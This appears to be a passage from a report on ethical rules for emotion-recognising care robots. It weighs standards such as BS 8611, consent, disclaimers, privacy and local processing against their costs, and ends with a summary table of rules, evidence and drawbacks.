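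BS 8611 is a British standard for the ethical design and use of robots, published by BSI, the national standards body. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* says the standard gives guidance on identifying and reducing ethical harm throughout a robot's life. The current edition covers psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones, and is meant for managers and operators as well as designers (BSI, 2023). A care home manager could therefore use it before buying a NAO. IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe* reported that the 2016 edition advised against making robots capable of deception. Taken literally, this would prevent a robot from telling someone "I missed you". The same article reported that the 2016 edition also said a human must always be responsible for a robot's behaviour.

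IEEE's and BSI's descriptions of these standards don't name any robot that follows them, so a buyer can't use the descriptions to tell whether any product does. The descriptions also don't report any tests of whether following the standards makes users better off.

One attempt to certify emotion software shows how much a certificate can leave out. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the facial software from an art installation in which viewers' expressions change the course of a film, and assessed it against a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The original version had too little data on race and age to check its fairness. After they improved the data and the model, the new version met the criteria for fairness and reliability.

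The team had no time to assess the other dimensions with a medium risk. The catalogue's remaining four dimensions are autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection, and residents would care about all of them. The team was also assessing its own system, and it says that passing the assessment does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act.

Some researchers have based design rules on work with users. Van Maris used the studies described earlier to develop a framework for robots that express emotion, then surveyed the general public about it and revised it. The survey could show whether people agreed with the framework, but not whether robots designed with it do less harm. The framework also concerns the emotions a robot displays, not the ones it tries to detect.

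### When the rules conflict

Frequent questions would interrupt residents. In the earlier example, the software raised 130 alarms in 1,000 checks. If the robot asked about 70 per cent of them, residents would hear 91 questions. Kim proposes machine-readable preferences that could include an "interruption budget" and a list of emotions the system may ask about. If Ruth allowed two questions a day, the robot would have to stay silent after most alarms. Under the threshold rule, it should already stay silent when a guess is weak.

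Telling people about the machine's limits can also be intrusive. *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends that emotionally responsive systems give a disclaimer at the start of every interaction and at regular intervals, in speech as well as on a display where possible. The disclaimer would say that the system is artificial, has no consciousness or emotions, and can't make moral judgements or give professional advice without certification and expert oversight. A NAO that greeted ten residents three times a day would recite this at least 30 times a day, and Ruth would hear much of it from her chair. Edith might need the reminders because she forgets them. Individual settings would help, but Ruth would still hear Edith's reminders in a shared room.

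Protecting privacy can make unfairness harder to detect. Autischer and colleagues needed information about race and age to check whether their software worked equally well for different groups. A home that stores nothing about its residents can't find out whether the robot misreads the oldest ones more often. Volunteers could take part in a separate test, so the home would not have to keep such records on everyone.

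Processing images on the robot keeps them in the building but limits the size of the software. For faces, the loss of accuracy may be small, since the compact network that Yahyaoui and colleagues chose for their robot was nearly as accurate as their best one. Reading emotion from words could be harder to do locally, because GPT-4, which runs on remote servers, did much better than the facial software in the Sanbot study. That study didn't compare GPT-4 with a smaller model on the robot, so it's unclear how much accuracy would be lost by keeping conversations local. Local processing also doesn't help residents who don't want a robot to read their emotions at all.

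| Rule | Risk addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facial expression recognition | Misread faces, loss of privacy | Argument; no user test in Bryant and Howard | Robot may seem less socially able and can't detect distress in a face |
| Visible cues only | Unfounded claims about feelings | Argument; no user test in Bryant and Howard | Permits few responses if applied strictly |
| Explicit consent | Reading people who would refuse | Video study of 200 people, about sharing inferences | Hard to apply to visitors and people with dementia |
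| Limits by context | Reading people at sensitive moments | Argument; no user test in Bryant and Howard | Constant oversight, and perhaps more sensing |
| Person has the final say; robot asks and accepts correction | Software overruling people | Simulation by Kim, without participants | About 70 per cent of decisions left to the user |
| Meaning worked out together | Assuming a cue means the same for everyone | Theory and therapy practice; no test of such a robot in Bucci and colleagues | Time, stored information and a risk of steering the person |
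| Support instead of correction | Suppressing appropriate sadness | Review of 53 studies by Liu and colleagues, not a test of the rule | Success is harder to measure |
| Showing uncertainty | False confidence | Argument by Inoshita | Carers may misunderstand the scores |
| Forgetting on request | Lasting records of emotion | Argument by analogy with data protection rights | Robot may repeat old mistakes |
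| Repeated disclaimers | Believing that the robot has feelings | Recommendation in *Feeling Machines* | Frequent interruptions |
| Local processing | Images leaving the building | Benchmark scores of 70 and 72 per cent for faces | Possibly weaker analysis of words |
| Technical standards | Careless or dishonest design | Expert consensus; no user tests in IEEE's or BSI's descriptions | Time and paperwork, with no guarantee of benefit |
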